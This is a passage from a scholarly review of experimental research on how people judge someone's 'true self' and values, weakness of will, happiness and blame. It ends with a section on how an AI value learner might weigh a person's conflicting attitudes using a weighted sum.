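If people tend to see what they consider good as part of someone's true self, this may also affect how they answer questions that don't mention a true self. Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder (2009) found that people's moral views influence what they say another person *values*. Newman and colleagues argue that beliefs about the true self explain this finding and three similar ones about happiness, weakness of will, and praise and blame.

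### George and his mirror image

Knobe and Roedder used George's story, in which he feels an unwanted pull toward discrimination, and a reversed version. In the reversed version, a man we'll call Henry shares the outlook of his racist culture but feels an unwanted pull toward equality.

On Watson's 1975 account, neither pull counts as a value, because each man judges that he ought to act against it. Frankfurt's account gives the same result, because neither man wants the pull to move him. Newman and colleagues mention similar accounts by two other philosophers. Michael Smith thinks a person values something only if he believes it is good, and David Lewis thinks a person values something only if he wants to desire it.

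Most people agree with these philosophers about George and deny that he values discrimination. But they tend to say that Henry does value equality.

Watson could fairly reply that he was defining a term for a theory of freedom, and that how people use the word "values" cannot refute that theory. But he introduced his distinction with examples he expected readers to recognise, such as the mother with an urge to drown her child and the squash player who wants to hit his opponent. Both are urges to do something wrong. If readers agree that the mother does not value drowning her child partly because drowning a child is wrong, the example supports his theory less than it seems to.

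George and Henry feel drawn toward different things, so something other than the participants' morals might explain the different answers. Kauppinen describes a second study by Knobe and Roedder that avoids this problem. A Mormon Bible study group and visitors to a Manhattan park read the same story about Susan, who grew up religious and became an atheist in college. She now thinks premarital sex is acceptable and wants to sleep with her future husband, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. The Mormons thought refraining from premarital sex was good and said that Susan valued it. The park-goers thought refraining was neither good nor bad and said that she didn't value it.

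The groups differed in more than their opinion of premarital sex. Members of a Bible study group, for example, may know from experience how much religious guilt can mean to the person who feels it. But the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply apply Watson's or Frankfurt's test, since Susan's judgment and her second-order desire were the same for both groups.

### Adding a question about the true self

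In their first experiment, Newman and colleagues gave 54 students either George's story or Henry's. The students rated how far they agreed that, despite his conscious beliefs, the man "actually values" what he feels drawn toward. They then rated whether his true self, his feelings and his beliefs were drawing him that way. The table shows the mean ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

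| Statement | Henry and equality | George and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him toward it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him toward it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him toward it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Students agreed more that Henry values equality than that George values discrimination, and their answers about the men's true selves differed in the same way. Their ratings of feelings and beliefs did not differ significantly between the two men, which counts against the explanation that students doubted Henry's racist beliefs more than George's belief in equality.

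But if about half the students read each story, the average answer about Henry, 4.41, is too close to the midpoint of 5 to show that students in general thought he valued equality. Their answer about George was a clear no. Watson's and Frankfurt's accounts imply an equally clear no about Henry, so the difference still counts against those accounts as descriptions of how people use the word "value". The researchers did not ask whether Henry values discrimination, and some students may have thought he values both.

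This experiment does not rule out Kauppinen's explanation by charity. He thinks people fill in the gaps in Henry's story to make sense of him, perhaps by imagining that he has begun to doubt what he learned as a child. To test this, Kauppinen proposed asking whether such a man probably feels bad when he sees anyone in serious pain, regardless of race, or wants friends of any race who share his interests. If Kauppinen is right, people who say yes should also be more likely to say that the man values equality. Newman and colleagues asked only about feelings and beliefs already mentioned in the stories, so we can learn little from their results about any further attitudes people may have imagined.

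Kauppinen's claim about guilt now looks unnecessary to his account. In the version he discussed, George felt guilty about treating people equally, which Kauppinen found almost unintelligible in someone who believes in equality. He suggested that readers would discount this guilt as a glitch. The stories that Newman and colleagues used mention no guilt, only a pull and a wish to be rid of it, and people still gave different answers about the two men.

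Kauppinen agrees with Newman and colleagues that people take Henry's good attitudes to be more deeply anchored in his true self, but they disagree about how people reach this judgment. Kauppinen thinks people first imagine a fuller psychology for Henry, in which his sympathy connects with much else that he feels and does. Newman and colleagues think people can place an attitude in Henry's true self because it is good, even when they believe he and George have the same beliefs and feelings.

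### What mediation analysis can show

Newman and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to test whether the true-self ratings could account for the story's effect on the valuing ratings. They estimated how much the choice of story shifted the true-self ratings, and how closely the true-self and valuing ratings were related after adjusting for which story each participant read. Multiplying the two estimates gives the *indirect effect*, the part of the difference in valuing that could be explained by the true-self ratings.

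This number will rarely be exactly zero, even if there is no real indirect effect. The researchers therefore *bootstrap* it by drawing many random samples from their own data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the indirect effect each time. If the middle 95% of the results all lie on one side of zero, they treat the effect as real. In the first experiment, this range was −1.64 to −0.12 for the true self. Ratings of feelings and beliefs showed no significant indirect effect.

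This analysis, like Faraci and Shoemaker's analysis of praise and blame for Tom, cannot establish which judgment came first. The researchers randomly assigned students to stories, but they measured the two judgments without manipulating either. Students also answered the question about valuing before the one about the true self, so they may have based the second answer on the first. Or both answers might express a single impression of what Henry is really like, in which case neither explains the other.

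The experiments have an important safeguard against researchers adjusting their stories, deliberately or not, until they get the result they expect. Newman and colleagues took the stories from earlier studies that were not about the true self, and analysed all four effects in much the same way.

### Happiness

Psychologists generally consider a person happy if she often feels good, seldom feels bad and is satisfied with her life. In one pair of stories, Maria meets all three conditions. Some participants read that she is a devoted mother who still makes time for her old friends. Others read that she chases celebrities in Los Angeles, spends most nights drinking or partying, and no longer bothers to be honest or kind to old friends unless they know someone famous. Other pairs contrasted a nurse who helps patients with one who poisons them, and a man who cares for his niece with one who molests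 her.

The 161 participants each read one story and rated the character's happiness from 1 to 7. On average, they thought the bad characters were happy, but less so than the good ones (5.21 versus 6.25). Participants also rated whether the character felt very differently about her life "deep down" than she did on the surface, and they agreed more for the bad characters (5.35) than for the good ones (3.93).

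Newman and colleagues also asked people whether the character was living as she should. The data fitted a chain in which her behaviour affected this moral judgment, which affected beliefs about how she felt deep down, which in turn affected the happiness ratings. When the researchers swapped the order of the moral judgment and the belief about deep feelings, the indirect effect was no longer significant. Happiness came last in both chains, so these analyses do not test whether people first judged that the poisoner could not really be happy and then inferred that she must feel different deep down.

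The question about deep feelings is also a poor measure of whether someone's true self is good. Participants who agreed with it might have thought the poisoner was a good woman with a troubled conscience or a bad woman afraid of getting caught.

### Weakness of will

John is a professional assassin. In one story, he decides it would be best to quit, but the money tempts him and he kills again. In the other, he decides it would be best to go on killing, but a feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for other work. In both stories, he acts against his decision and his judgment of what is best, so the traditional philosophical account counts him as weak-willed both times. The second story, like Huck's, is a case of inverse akrasia.

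Paulo Sousa and Carlos Mauro, who wrote these stories, had found that people called John weak-willed when he killed but not when he quit. Newman and colleagues repeated the study with 139 people, some of whom read a similar story about a robber. On a scale from 1 to 9, agreement that John showed weakness of will averaged 5.73 when he did wrong and 2.74 when he did right. Agreement that he had gone against his true self averaged 3.42 when he did wrong and 2.67 when he did right.

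Newman and colleagues conclude that people call an action weak-willed to the extent that they think it goes against the person's true self. The true-self ratings differed significantly, but only by 0.75 points, while the ratings of weakness differed by 2.99. The indirect effect was also significant but small, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44. Most of the difference in weakness ratings must therefore come from something else. For example, people may hear "weakness of will" as a criticism and see nothing to criticise in an assassin who stops killing.

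Both true-self averages are also well below the midpoint. Even when John had resolved to give up killing, participants tended to deny that another murder went against who he truly was. They were slightly more willing to see good in him in that story, but they don't seem to have thought his true self was good.

### Praise, blame and what people want to want

Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, compared deliberate actions with actions performed on an overwhelming impulse. In one pair of stories, Jack smashes the window of a car parked too close to his, either calmly or in uncontrollable anger. In another pair, he gives a homeless man his only jacket in freezing weather, either deliberately or out of uncontrollable sympathy. In their first experiment, 189 Yale students blamed impulsive wrongdoers less than deliberate ones, but praised impulsive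 good deeds about as much as deliberate ones.

Pizarro and colleagues explained this with Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which they call *metadesires*. On their account, people assume that Jack would be glad to feel sympathy and would rather not feel such rage. People therefore partly excuse what he does in anger, because it conflicts with what he wants to want, but they don't reduce his credit for what he does out of sympathy.

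To test this, Pizarro and colleagues told 47 students about some people who acted on an impulse they would rather not have had. Praise for good deeds now fell too. In a further experiment, 37 students rated how much each person wanted to have his impulse, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.8 for good deeds and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the asymmetry between praise and blame was no longer statistically significant.

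If this explanation is right, ordinary people may hold a theory of responsibility much like Frankfurt's. Their moral views would matter only because people use those views to guess what Jack wants to want when nobody has told them.

Newman and colleagues tested this explanation against their own with 327 people, who each read one story. The table shows the mean ratings on nine-point scales, where higher numbers mean more of what was rated.

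| Action | Blame or praise | Reflects his true self | He wanted the impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, deliberate | 7.93 | 7.11 | 6.18 |
| Bad, impulsive | 7.24 | 6.11 | 4.81 |
| Good, deliberate | 6.96 | 7.18 | 6.76 |
| Good, impulsive | 6.66 | 7.14 | 5.53 |

Impulsiveness lowered the true-self ratings by a full point for bad actions but barely lowered them for good ones. It lowered the metadesire ratings by more than a point for both. The metadesire ratings therefore don't explain why people excuse the angry man but give the sympathetic one full credit. In the mediation analysis, only the true-self ratings had a significant indirect effect.

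But this experiment gives only weak evidence of the asymmetry it was meant to explain. Impulsiveness lowered blame by 0.69 points and praise by 0.30. Only the drop in blame was significant, but this doesn't establish that the two drops differ. The direct test of that difference gave p = .08, above the usual threshold of .05.

Newman and colleagues also measured metadesires with only one of the three questions that Pizarro and colleagues averaged, and a single question is usually a noisier measure. Each of Pizarro's students also read about both good and bad actions, which may have made the contrast more obvious. The null result is a reason to doubt the metadesire explanation but does not refute it. It also does not undermine the experiment in which Pizarro and colleagues told students about the metadesires. Praise fell when students learned that someone did not want his good impulse, so metadesires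 do seem to affect praise.

Henry's case is a much bigger problem for the metadesire explanation. Readers learn from the story that he wishes he could stop feeling the pull of equality, so they do not have to guess what he wants to want. If people judged what Henry values by his metadesires, they would be as firm in denying that he values equality as they are in denying that George values discrimination. Knobe (2024) continues to press this objection to Frankfurt's approach in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, which begins with Sandra, a heroin addict who wishes she did not crave another hit, and then reverses her case.

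Metadesires might still influence how people see Henry. The first experiment didn't include a racist who feels drawn toward equality and has no wish to stop feeling that way. People might be much more confident that such a man values equality, which would help explain why their answers about Henry were so lukewarm.

Other explanations of the difference between praise and blame do not involve the self. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) propose that people use blame mainly to punish and to signal their own character, and praise mainly to build relationships. Someone looking for friends and allies may then have little reason to withhold praise from a man overcome by sympathy. Pizarro had considered a similar idea in 2003, but objected that it could not explain why people received less praise when they disowned their good impulses. The newer proposal could answer this objection, since a man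 who wishes he were less sympathetic is a less promising friend.

### Telling people that someone is evil deep down

Mediation analysis cannot establish causation, so Newman and colleagues ran a fifth experiment in which they tried to change beliefs about the true self directly. The 570 participants first read about a man named John. Half read that he sometimes did good things but was "a fundamentally evil person" deep down, with no compassion for anyone. The other half read that he sometimes did bad things but was fundamentally good. Both descriptions included a confused period in his twenties when he abused drugs and alcohol. Participants then read one of the stories from the earlier experiments, presented as an episode from that period.

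The description strongly affected what participants thought of John's true self. The reported averages run opposite to the stated scale (1 for fundamentally evil, 7 for fundamentally good), probably because of a labelling mistake.

The researchers predicted that people who thought John was evil deep down would more readily say that he valued discrimination when he felt a pull toward it, that he was happy living badly, that he was weak-willed if he failed to carry out a murder or theft, and that he deserved blame for an impulsive wrong. With the stories combined, the results supported this prediction (p = .003). The table shows the size of the effect for each kind of judgment as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

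| Judgment | Effect of an evil true self (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.53 |
| Blame | 0.35 |
| Weakness of will | 0.16 |
| Valuing | 0.10 |

The effects did not differ significantly from one another. But if the eight groups were about equal in size, each had around 70 people, so differences of 0.10 or 0.16 could easily arise by chance. The direct evidence is therefore weakest for valuing, Knobe and Roedder's original subject.

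Newman and colleagues suggest that the effects were modest because people keep looking for some good even in an evil man, as audiences do with Darth Vader in *Star Wars*. They may be right, but we would also expect small effects if beliefs about the true self only modestly influenced these judgments.

People called John happier when he was evil to the core than when he was good. This rules out the explanation that people avoid calling bad characters happy because the word sounds like approval of how they live. If that were the reason, they would have been at least as reluctant to call the evil John happy as the good one.

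However, besides John's true self, the descriptions also differed in whether he later felt remorse about that time in his life and whether he cared about other people's well-being. A man without compassion can enjoy a cruel life more than a man who cares about his victims. Participants could have drawn that conclusion from the facts about John's emotions, without any idea of a true self.

The experiment also tested only one side of each asymmetry. Participants never judged whether an evil John valued equality when he felt a pull toward it, or whether he was happy living a good life. To find out whether beliefs about the true self produce the difference between Henry and George, researchers would need to give both stories to people who think the man is good and to people who think he is evil. If Newman and colleagues are right, the usual difference should shrink or reverse when people think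 he is evil. Lee and Feldman's large replication does not help here, because it concerned the tendency to see the true self as good, not its effect on these other judgments.

### Intentional action

Newman and colleagues took their method from Chandra Sripada and Sara Konrath (2011), who used it on a better-known puzzle. In the two stories in Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, the chairman of a company approves a new program to make money. He knows it will also affect the environment, and says he doesn't care about that at all. The program harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other. According to In-Mind, 82% of people in the original study said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

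Knobe thinks people's moral judgments affect whether they see the chairman's action as intentional. He cites research in which people who disagreed about the morality of harming the environment also disagreed about whether the chairman had acted intentionally. Sripada and Konrath looked instead at the attitudes people attribute to the chairman, asking participants to rate him from very anti-environment to very pro-environment. The more anti-environment participants thought he was, the more they tended to say he harmed the environment intentionally, and these ratings mediated the difference in intentionality judgments between the two stories.

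This looks similar to Henry's case, except that here people count an action as intentional because it fits a *bad* attitude. Newman and colleagues reply that Sripada and Konrath asked about the chairman's general attitudes, not his true self. The results therefore don't rule out that people think he is hostile to the environment but still believe he is a better man deep down.

The chairman also differs from Henry in having no inner conflict. Nothing in his story suggests that he cares about the environment, so people who want to think well of him have little evidence to support that view. Kauppinen observes that we have no trouble attributing terrible values to Hitler, and adds that this is why it matters that George and Susan are divided. He reports that Knobe and Roedder treated an observer's own values as something like a tie-breaker. On that view, people's morals should most influence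 what they say someone values when that person's own attitudes conflict.

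## Whether true-self judgments report a fact about the person

Observers may use their own morals to decide which of a person's conflicting attitudes is really that person's own, but those morals can still be a reasonable guide. Someone who knows little about Henry might guess that his better side is the deeper one, and be right. Whether such judgments are evidence about Henry depends partly on why people make them.

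### Why people see true selves as good

One possible explanation of the good-true-self effect is *motivated optimism*, the idea that people believe others are good deep down because believing this benefits them, for example by making them happier or more trusting. If this is right, the effect should be limited to people, or at least to things we have a motive to think well of. It should also be weaker among misanthropes and when observers judge members of a group they fear.

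Most of the evidence goes against these predictions. Misanthropes rate other people's true selves about as favourably as anyone else does. Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble ‘True Self’ May Help Heal Our Divisions* describes an experiment that De Freitas and Cikara ran two months after the San Bernardino shootings. In it, 613 Americans read about good or bad behaviour by men with Arab or traditionally American names. The participants judged the true selves of both groups to be equally good.

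The effect also extends beyond people. In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues described changes in a nation, a rock band, a physics paper, a university and a conference. In one story, a band that mostly wrote moving songs changed some members and then mostly wrote superficial, commercial ones. Another story reversed the change. The 234 participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the thing was no longer the same. The mean rating was 5.67 when it got worse and 4.99 when it got better.

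Few people have a stake in whether a physics paper is good deep down, so motivated optimism does not easily explain this result. But both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to think that even an improved band was no longer the same band. They thought so less firmly than they did about a band that had declined.

The last experiment tested whether beliefs about a thing's essence cause these judgments. The 640 participants read about an institute in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half read that the academic subjects were its real essence, and half that Nazi ideology was. In the story, a new rector then abolished one of the two. The table shows how strongly participants agreed that it was no longer the same institute.

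| Its essence, according to the story | Rector abolishes academic subjects | Rector abolishes Nazi ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Nazi ideology | 4.04 | 5.46 |

How readily people said "it isn't the same institute" depended on what they had read about the institute's essence. If they had said it only to express disapproval, they would have said it most readily whenever the institute became wholly Nazi.

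Motivation may still contribute when people judge themselves. Two commentators on the review by Strohminger and colleagues, Gloria Origgi and Ophelia Deroy, compared belief in a good true self to the ways people flatter themselves. Strohminger objected in *Nina Strohminger’s response* that people think well of other people's true selves too. She is right that self-flattery cannot explain the whole effect, but it could explain why Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 11 points better than the average person's.

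*Psychological essentialism* is the habit of assuming that a thing has a hidden, lasting nature that explains its visible features and makes it what it is. If belief in a true self comes from this habit, people should describe true selves much as they describe other essences. People who see essences elsewhere should also believe more strongly in true selves, and changing one belief should change the other.

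The eight studies in Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian's *Why Do People Believe in a "True Self"?* (2019) confirmed all three predictions. According to SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists, people who believed more strongly in true selves were more likely to think of girls as a fundamentally distinct kind of person. Articles that supported or challenged essentialist beliefs about other subjects changed how strongly readers believed in true selves.

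These studies help explain why people believe in true selves, but not why they think true selves are good. Christy made this point himself when he reviewed Lee and Feldman's replication for Peer Community In. Essences can also be bad. People often attribute bad essences to groups they dislike, and another commentator, Victoria Fomina, mentioned the evil spirits of folklore. An essentialist explanation therefore also needs a principle that connects essences with goodness.

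De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may treat whatever serves a thing's purpose as essential to it. Perhaps people think that bands exist to make meaningful music, physics papers to contribute to science, and human beings to be morally good. This would explain why moral goodness matters so much in people and musical quality in bands. It also predicts no such effect for things without a purpose, such as rocks.

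The researchers left that prediction for later work. The five things in their first experiment all have obvious purposes, so the results fit both this idea and a general tendency to see essences as good. If people think our purpose is specifically moral, it is also harder to explain why they count valued nonmoral traits as part of the true self.

Morality might instead matter because it holds relationships together. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expected to change more if they lost a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, than if they lost a controversial one, such as one about abortion. The expected effect on their relationships statistically accounted for part of this difference. But a cruel brother who became kind would also transform his relationships, so this account alone does not explain why improvement and decline have different effects.

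The best-supported explanation of true-self judgments is that people believe things have essences and tend to see those essences as good, although researchers have not established where the tendency to see them as good comes from. This explanation gives us a reason to distrust true-self judgments. People judge a physics paper in a similar way, even though it presumably has no hidden nature for them to detect. They could therefore make the same judgments about each other out of habit, whether or not people have true selves.

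### The argument that the true self is a fiction

Strohminger and colleagues end their review by arguing that the true self does not exist. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. What people place in someone's true self depends on what they themselves value.
2. No evidence about that person can count against what people say about his true self.
3. A concept that is subjective and unverifiable in these ways cannot be a scientific concept, one that describes how the mind works.
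4. The true self is therefore a fiction, though perhaps a useful one.

According to Strohminger, she and her two co-authors would have preferred to remain agnostic about this conclusion, and they added the argument for it only because their editor insisted. She was later glad the editor had pushed them.

The last step does not follow from the premises. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants, so "weed" is not a botanical category. But the dandelions are real, and so is the gardener's reason for calling them weeds. Strohminger and colleagues would need the further premise that people who talk about true selves mean to describe something hidden in the person's mind, independent of anyone's values, which is probably true of many people.

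### Do observers disagree because there is no fact?

The experiments on Omar, Ralph and Mark support the first premise. Strohminger and colleagues add that people with high psychopathy scores give moral traits less weight when they judge whether someone is still the same person. But people with different moral views can disagree about something real.

Simon Cullen's commentary *The true self and the situation*, published by the International Cognition & Culture Institute, describes unpublished studies in which people with different moral views disagreed about the causes of actions. People who thought abortion was evil were far more likely to say that a woman had ended her pregnancy because her boyfriend had recently left her. People who thought it was permissible tended to say the cause lay in the woman herself. We would not conclude that there is no fact about why she did it, because both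 groups may be letting their morals influence their answers.

True selves might exist even if observers project their own values onto them. Brent Strickland defends this possibility in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* He suggests that "true self" may refer to the desires and priorities, perhaps unconscious, that aim at a meaningful life. Observers who do not know what another person finds meaningful may do best to assume that it resembles what they themselves consider good.

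If liberals and conservatives disagree about Mark's true self because they lack information, they should disagree less as they learn more about him. Researchers could test this by giving both groups his diaries, interviews with his friends, and a record of what he did when nobody was watching. If the two groups came to agree about everything Mark believes, wants, feels and is likely to do, but still disagreed about his true self, it would be hard to say what further psychological fact they disagreed about.

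Strickland goes too far when he says that projection could be rational even if a man shouts from the rooftops that beating one's wife is good. The man might be deceiving himself, but what he says is evidence about what he values, so an observer who gives it no weight is disregarding evidence, not just filling in gaps where it is missing.

Sparby, Edelhäuser and Weger (2019), in *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*, also deny that disagreement about the true self shows it to be a fiction. They point out that people can be mistaken about their true selves, just as someone can claim to be rich when he has no money. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that there could be a fact about the true self. We can correct the man's claim by looking at his bank account, and we would need something comparable to check before we could correct a mistake about someone's true self.

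The first premise therefore gives us good reason to distrust observers' judgments as evidence, but it doesn't show that there is no fact for them to get right. Similarly, if a thermometer's reading depended on who was holding it, we would distrust the thermometer without concluding that the room had no temperature.

### Can evidence count against a true self?

The second premise could mean that people refuse to revise their beliefs about true selves, or that no evidence could test those beliefs. Strohminger and colleagues support the premise by observing that people call someone good deep down even when everything they know about that person suggests otherwise.

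As a claim about how people think, this is too strong. Many of Lee and Feldman's participants attributed bad changes to the true self. Newman and colleagues' participants also rated John's true self differently when told that he was fundamentally evil. But they were told what John was like deep down, whereas in ordinary life we have to infer this from what people do. A better experiment would describe a man's cruel acts one after another and record when, if ever, readers stopped believing that he was good underneath.

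Sparby and colleagues reply that science can investigate hidden things, since scientists invented microscopes to study what nobody could see. They admit that it is harder to defend the claim that a consistently cruel man is good deep down, but they answer that most people are capable of good and that even small acts of kindness would reveal this capacity.

That makes it too easy to count as having a good true self. As they acknowledge, one could equally point to a capacity for evil in almost everyone. They therefore propose that the true self is whatever unifies a person's life, including its good and bad acts. This may be a reasonable account of a whole life, but we cannot use it to decide which of George's conflicting attitudes is his own, because his life includes both.

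Strickland's proposal does better on this point. If a true self consists of the desires that make a person's life meaningful, we can find out that we were wrong about it. He compares the term "true self" to the Vikings' word for lightning, which referred to something real even though they thought lightning was bolts hurled by Thor. Likewise, people could be wrong to think that the true self never changes and still be talking about something that exists.

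But the desires that give a person's life meaning need not be good. A fanatic may find deep meaning in persecuting heretics. Strickland thinks that these desires may correlate almost perfectly with what individuals and cultures consider virtuous, but he gives little evidence for this. If he is wrong, the true self he describes could be real, but observers who identify it by moral goodness could often be mistaken about what it is.

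### The deep self is a different target

The argument does not apply directly to philosophers' accounts of the deep self. Frankfurt, Watson and Sripada each define it by facts about the person's psychology, such as which desire he wants to act on, what he judges worth doing or what he cares about. An observer who approves of drugs and one who condemns them should therefore agree on whether the addict's craving is his own. These facts can be hard to establish, but evidence can count against claims about them. For example, if a man would happily take Sripada's pill to stop caring about something, he probably did not care about it in the first place.

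Strohminger says in her response that the original experiments show the true self lies in neither first-order nor second-order desires, contrary to what various philosophers had proposed. But Frankfurt was trying to explain what it is for a person to side with one of his desires, and someone can side with a desire that every onlooker thinks is bad for him. The experiments would refute Frankfurt only if he were trying to describe what most people mean by "true self".

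But the experiments can still weaken the case for these theories indirectly. Philosophers often support a theory by asking whether what it implies about particular cases seems right, and readers' moral views may affect their answers, as with Watson's example of the mother who has an urge to drown her child. One safeguard is to test every theory on pairs such as George and Henry. If our confidence in a judgment changes between the two, our moral views are probably affecting it.

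Psychological facts also may not settle which theory to accept. Two people could agree about everything Huck judges and cares about and still disagree about which attitude is really his own. To settle the disagreement, they would need an argument about what the notion of ownership is for.

### An openly evaluative concept

Perhaps true-self judgments are not meant to be purely descriptive. Knobe develops an idea of this kind in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*. A *dual character concept* has two sets of criteria, one descriptive and one based on values. A woman who runs experiments for a living but cares nothing for the truth is a scientist by the descriptive criteria, but we might say that she is not a true scientist by the criteria based on values.

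Knobe applies the idea to Phineas Gage, whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". The man who survived the accident was obviously still Gage in one sense, but his friends may have meant that he no longer had what they valued most in him.

Psychologists disagree about how literally to take such remarks. In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) imagine Bob, a kind man who starts robbing stores and kicking dogs. They say people think Bob is no longer there. If the change goes the other way, people say he is still the same person, although he has changed just as much. Starmans and Bloom accept that people see these changes differently but deny that anyone thinks Bob has ceased to exist, since a trait can be the most important thing about a person without being necessary for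 his survival.

Starmans and Bloom are more convincing here. Someone who says "I'm not myself today" does not think he has been replaced, and Bob's sister would still expect Bob to repay the money he owed her. If remarks like these express what the speaker thinks matters most about a person, we should expect speakers with different values to disagree, and their disagreement would no longer be a sign that the true self is a fiction.

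This reply keeps the concept but gives up the idea that the judgments report only a fact about the person. If so, a friend who tells Pierpont that his desire for men is the real him is partly saying that it is the better side of him to live by. That part may be good advice, but it is not a discovery about Pierpont's psychology, and he could reasonably ask the friend to defend the values behind it.

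The concept may also be useful. Strohminger cites unpublished research by De Freitas and Cikara in which thinking about the true selves of people in another group reduced hostility toward them. But a belief can improve how people treat each other without being true, so Strohminger and colleagues can call the true self both useful and fictional.

Strohminger is open to a more modest kind of true self. If we set aside what observers project onto others, a person's understanding of his own true self might reflect something coherent, such as his personal values. She would then want to drop the term "true self", because it suggests a deep and lasting inner reality.

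People are not neutral observers of themselves either. *Understanding the Relationship Between Perceived Authenticity and Well-Being* (Rivera, Christy and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in which both introverts and extraverts felt more authentic when they acted extraverted. People also feel more authentic in a good mood or after remembering something moral they did. Looking back, they tend to see improvements in themselves as steps toward their true selves and declines as steps away. Asking Mark about himself would remove the influence of the observer's morals, but not that of his own morals or mood.

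### Tests that do not depend on the observer's morals

Stability is relatively easy to measure because researchers can check whether someone behaves consistently at work, at home and among friends without deciding which behaviour is good. Rivera and colleagues report that this kind of consistency has a mixed relationship with well-being, whereas feeling authentic predicts well-being much more reliably. This finding may count against consistency as a measure of authenticity, or against the idea that being authentic makes people happy.

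Consistency is also a poor test of whether an attitude is someone's own. A man who is cruel to his wife may be polite to his boss only because cruelty at work could get him fired. He behaves inconsistently, but his cruelty may be entirely his own.

Another approach is to compare what happens when people pursue different goals. The *self-concordance model* predicts that people work harder at goals that match their authentic interests and values, and that achieving those goals satisfies them more. Rivera and colleagues discuss it as an example of a theory on which the true self is real, and compare this to a craving for a hamburger, which a person can satisfy only by eating one. The model could in principle be applied to someone torn between two careers, regardless of what an observer thought of either.

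But satisfaction may depend on what people believe about their choices. Rivera and colleagues describe experiments that changed how well participants thought they knew their true selves, or how much they thought they had followed them. This affected how satisfied participants were with decisions they had already made. The manipulation could not have improved those decisions, so it must have changed how participants saw them.

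In another experiment, some people decided how to spend their free time by following their true selves, and others by thinking rationally. Both groups were equally satisfied. In the first group, satisfaction depended on how closely people felt they had followed their true selves, and in the second on how important their activities seemed. So someone who is happy with a choice may have acted on what was most their own, or may only believe they did.

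Strickland proposes treating regret as evidence of what a person really wanted. He cites Bronnie Ware, an Australian nurse who cared for people in the last twelve weeks of their lives and recorded what they told her. They often regretted working too much and chasing money or fame, and wished they had expressed their feelings and spent more time with friends and family.

One nurse's record of her patients is not a controlled study, and some of their regrets have a simpler explanation. Someone with a few weeks to live has little use for money and may value company more than ever. A woman who worked long hours at forty to pay for her children's education may sincerely regret those hours at eighty without having acted against her true self at the time. Memory is also a problem, because people rarely remember the past without bias (Stanley and De Brigard, 2019, *Moral Memories and the Belief in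 the Good Self*).

Later endorsement seems more promising, because we can ask people about it while they still have choices to make. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* reports Jennifer Rowe's suggestion that people might more readily see Gage as the same man if he had consciously embraced his new character. An experiment on this would show what influences observers, but to learn about the person being judged, researchers would have to follow real people over time.

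Researchers could recruit people facing a serious conflict, such as priests thinking of leaving the church to marry. At the start, each priest would say what he thought best, which desire he wanted to win, and which he would mourn if it disappeared. Religious and non-religious friends would separately say which side was his true self. Five years later, the researchers would ask him which side he now stood by and what he regretted.

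The study would need to include both priests who left and priests who stayed, because people often come to approve of whatever they have done. Suppose the friends' answers followed their own views about religion and predicted nothing about the priests, while what the priests cared about at the start predicted what they later endorsed. That would be good evidence that the friends were mostly reporting their own values and that the caring view had identified something real.

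No one appears to have run a study like this. Sparby and colleagues propose a different method, in which small groups of researchers examine their own experience, take notes and compare results. Their method could help people describe their conflicts more carefully, but it would not independently check those descriptions.

Even the study of priests would not settle every case. Successful indoctrination also produces lasting endorsement without regret, as in JoJo's case. On Arpaly's view, a new attitude can be deep and still disappear, so a priest's love for a woman could have been fully his own even if he no longer felt it five years later.

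## Using such judgments to teach a machine what people value

A value learner, which has to infer what people value, will meet some who are in conflict with themselves, as Pierpont and the unwilling addict are. It will then have to decide how much each side should count. The simplest way to write that decision down is as a weighted sum:

U = w·u(A) + (1 − w)·u(B)

A is the attitude the person sides with on reflection, such as the addict's wish to refrain, and B is the attitude that conflicts with it. For each option, u(A) and u(B) measure from 0 to 1 how well that option satisfies each attitude. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the learner recommends the option with the highest U.

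Suppose such a system had advised Pierpont during his years as a preacher. Staying celibate in his ministry would satisfy his faith completely and his desire for men not at all, so its total is w. Leaving to live with a man has a total of 1 − w. If these are the only options, the system recommends the ministry whenever w is above 0.5. Now add a church that would welcome him with a partner and that satisfies both his faith and his desire to 0.7. Its total is 0.7 whatever w is, so the system recommends it for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. A good compromise makes the exact weight less important. But Pierpont might have thought that such a church had abandoned the faith, in which case it would have scored much lower.

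The formula assumes that both attitudes can be scored on one scale. Doubling all the system's scores for B would favour B, just as lowering w would. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a single number like U suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade quality against cost. They think it is unsuitable for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life, because some of a person's values may not be comparable.

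A weighted sum also lets an attitude with very little weight affect the result. In Watson's example, a mother has an urge to drown her bawling child but sees nothing good in drowning him. With w at 0.99, the system would still accept a tiny loss in the child's safety to satisfy the urge, so w has to be exactly 1 to represent her correctly.

### Why behaviour does not fix the weight

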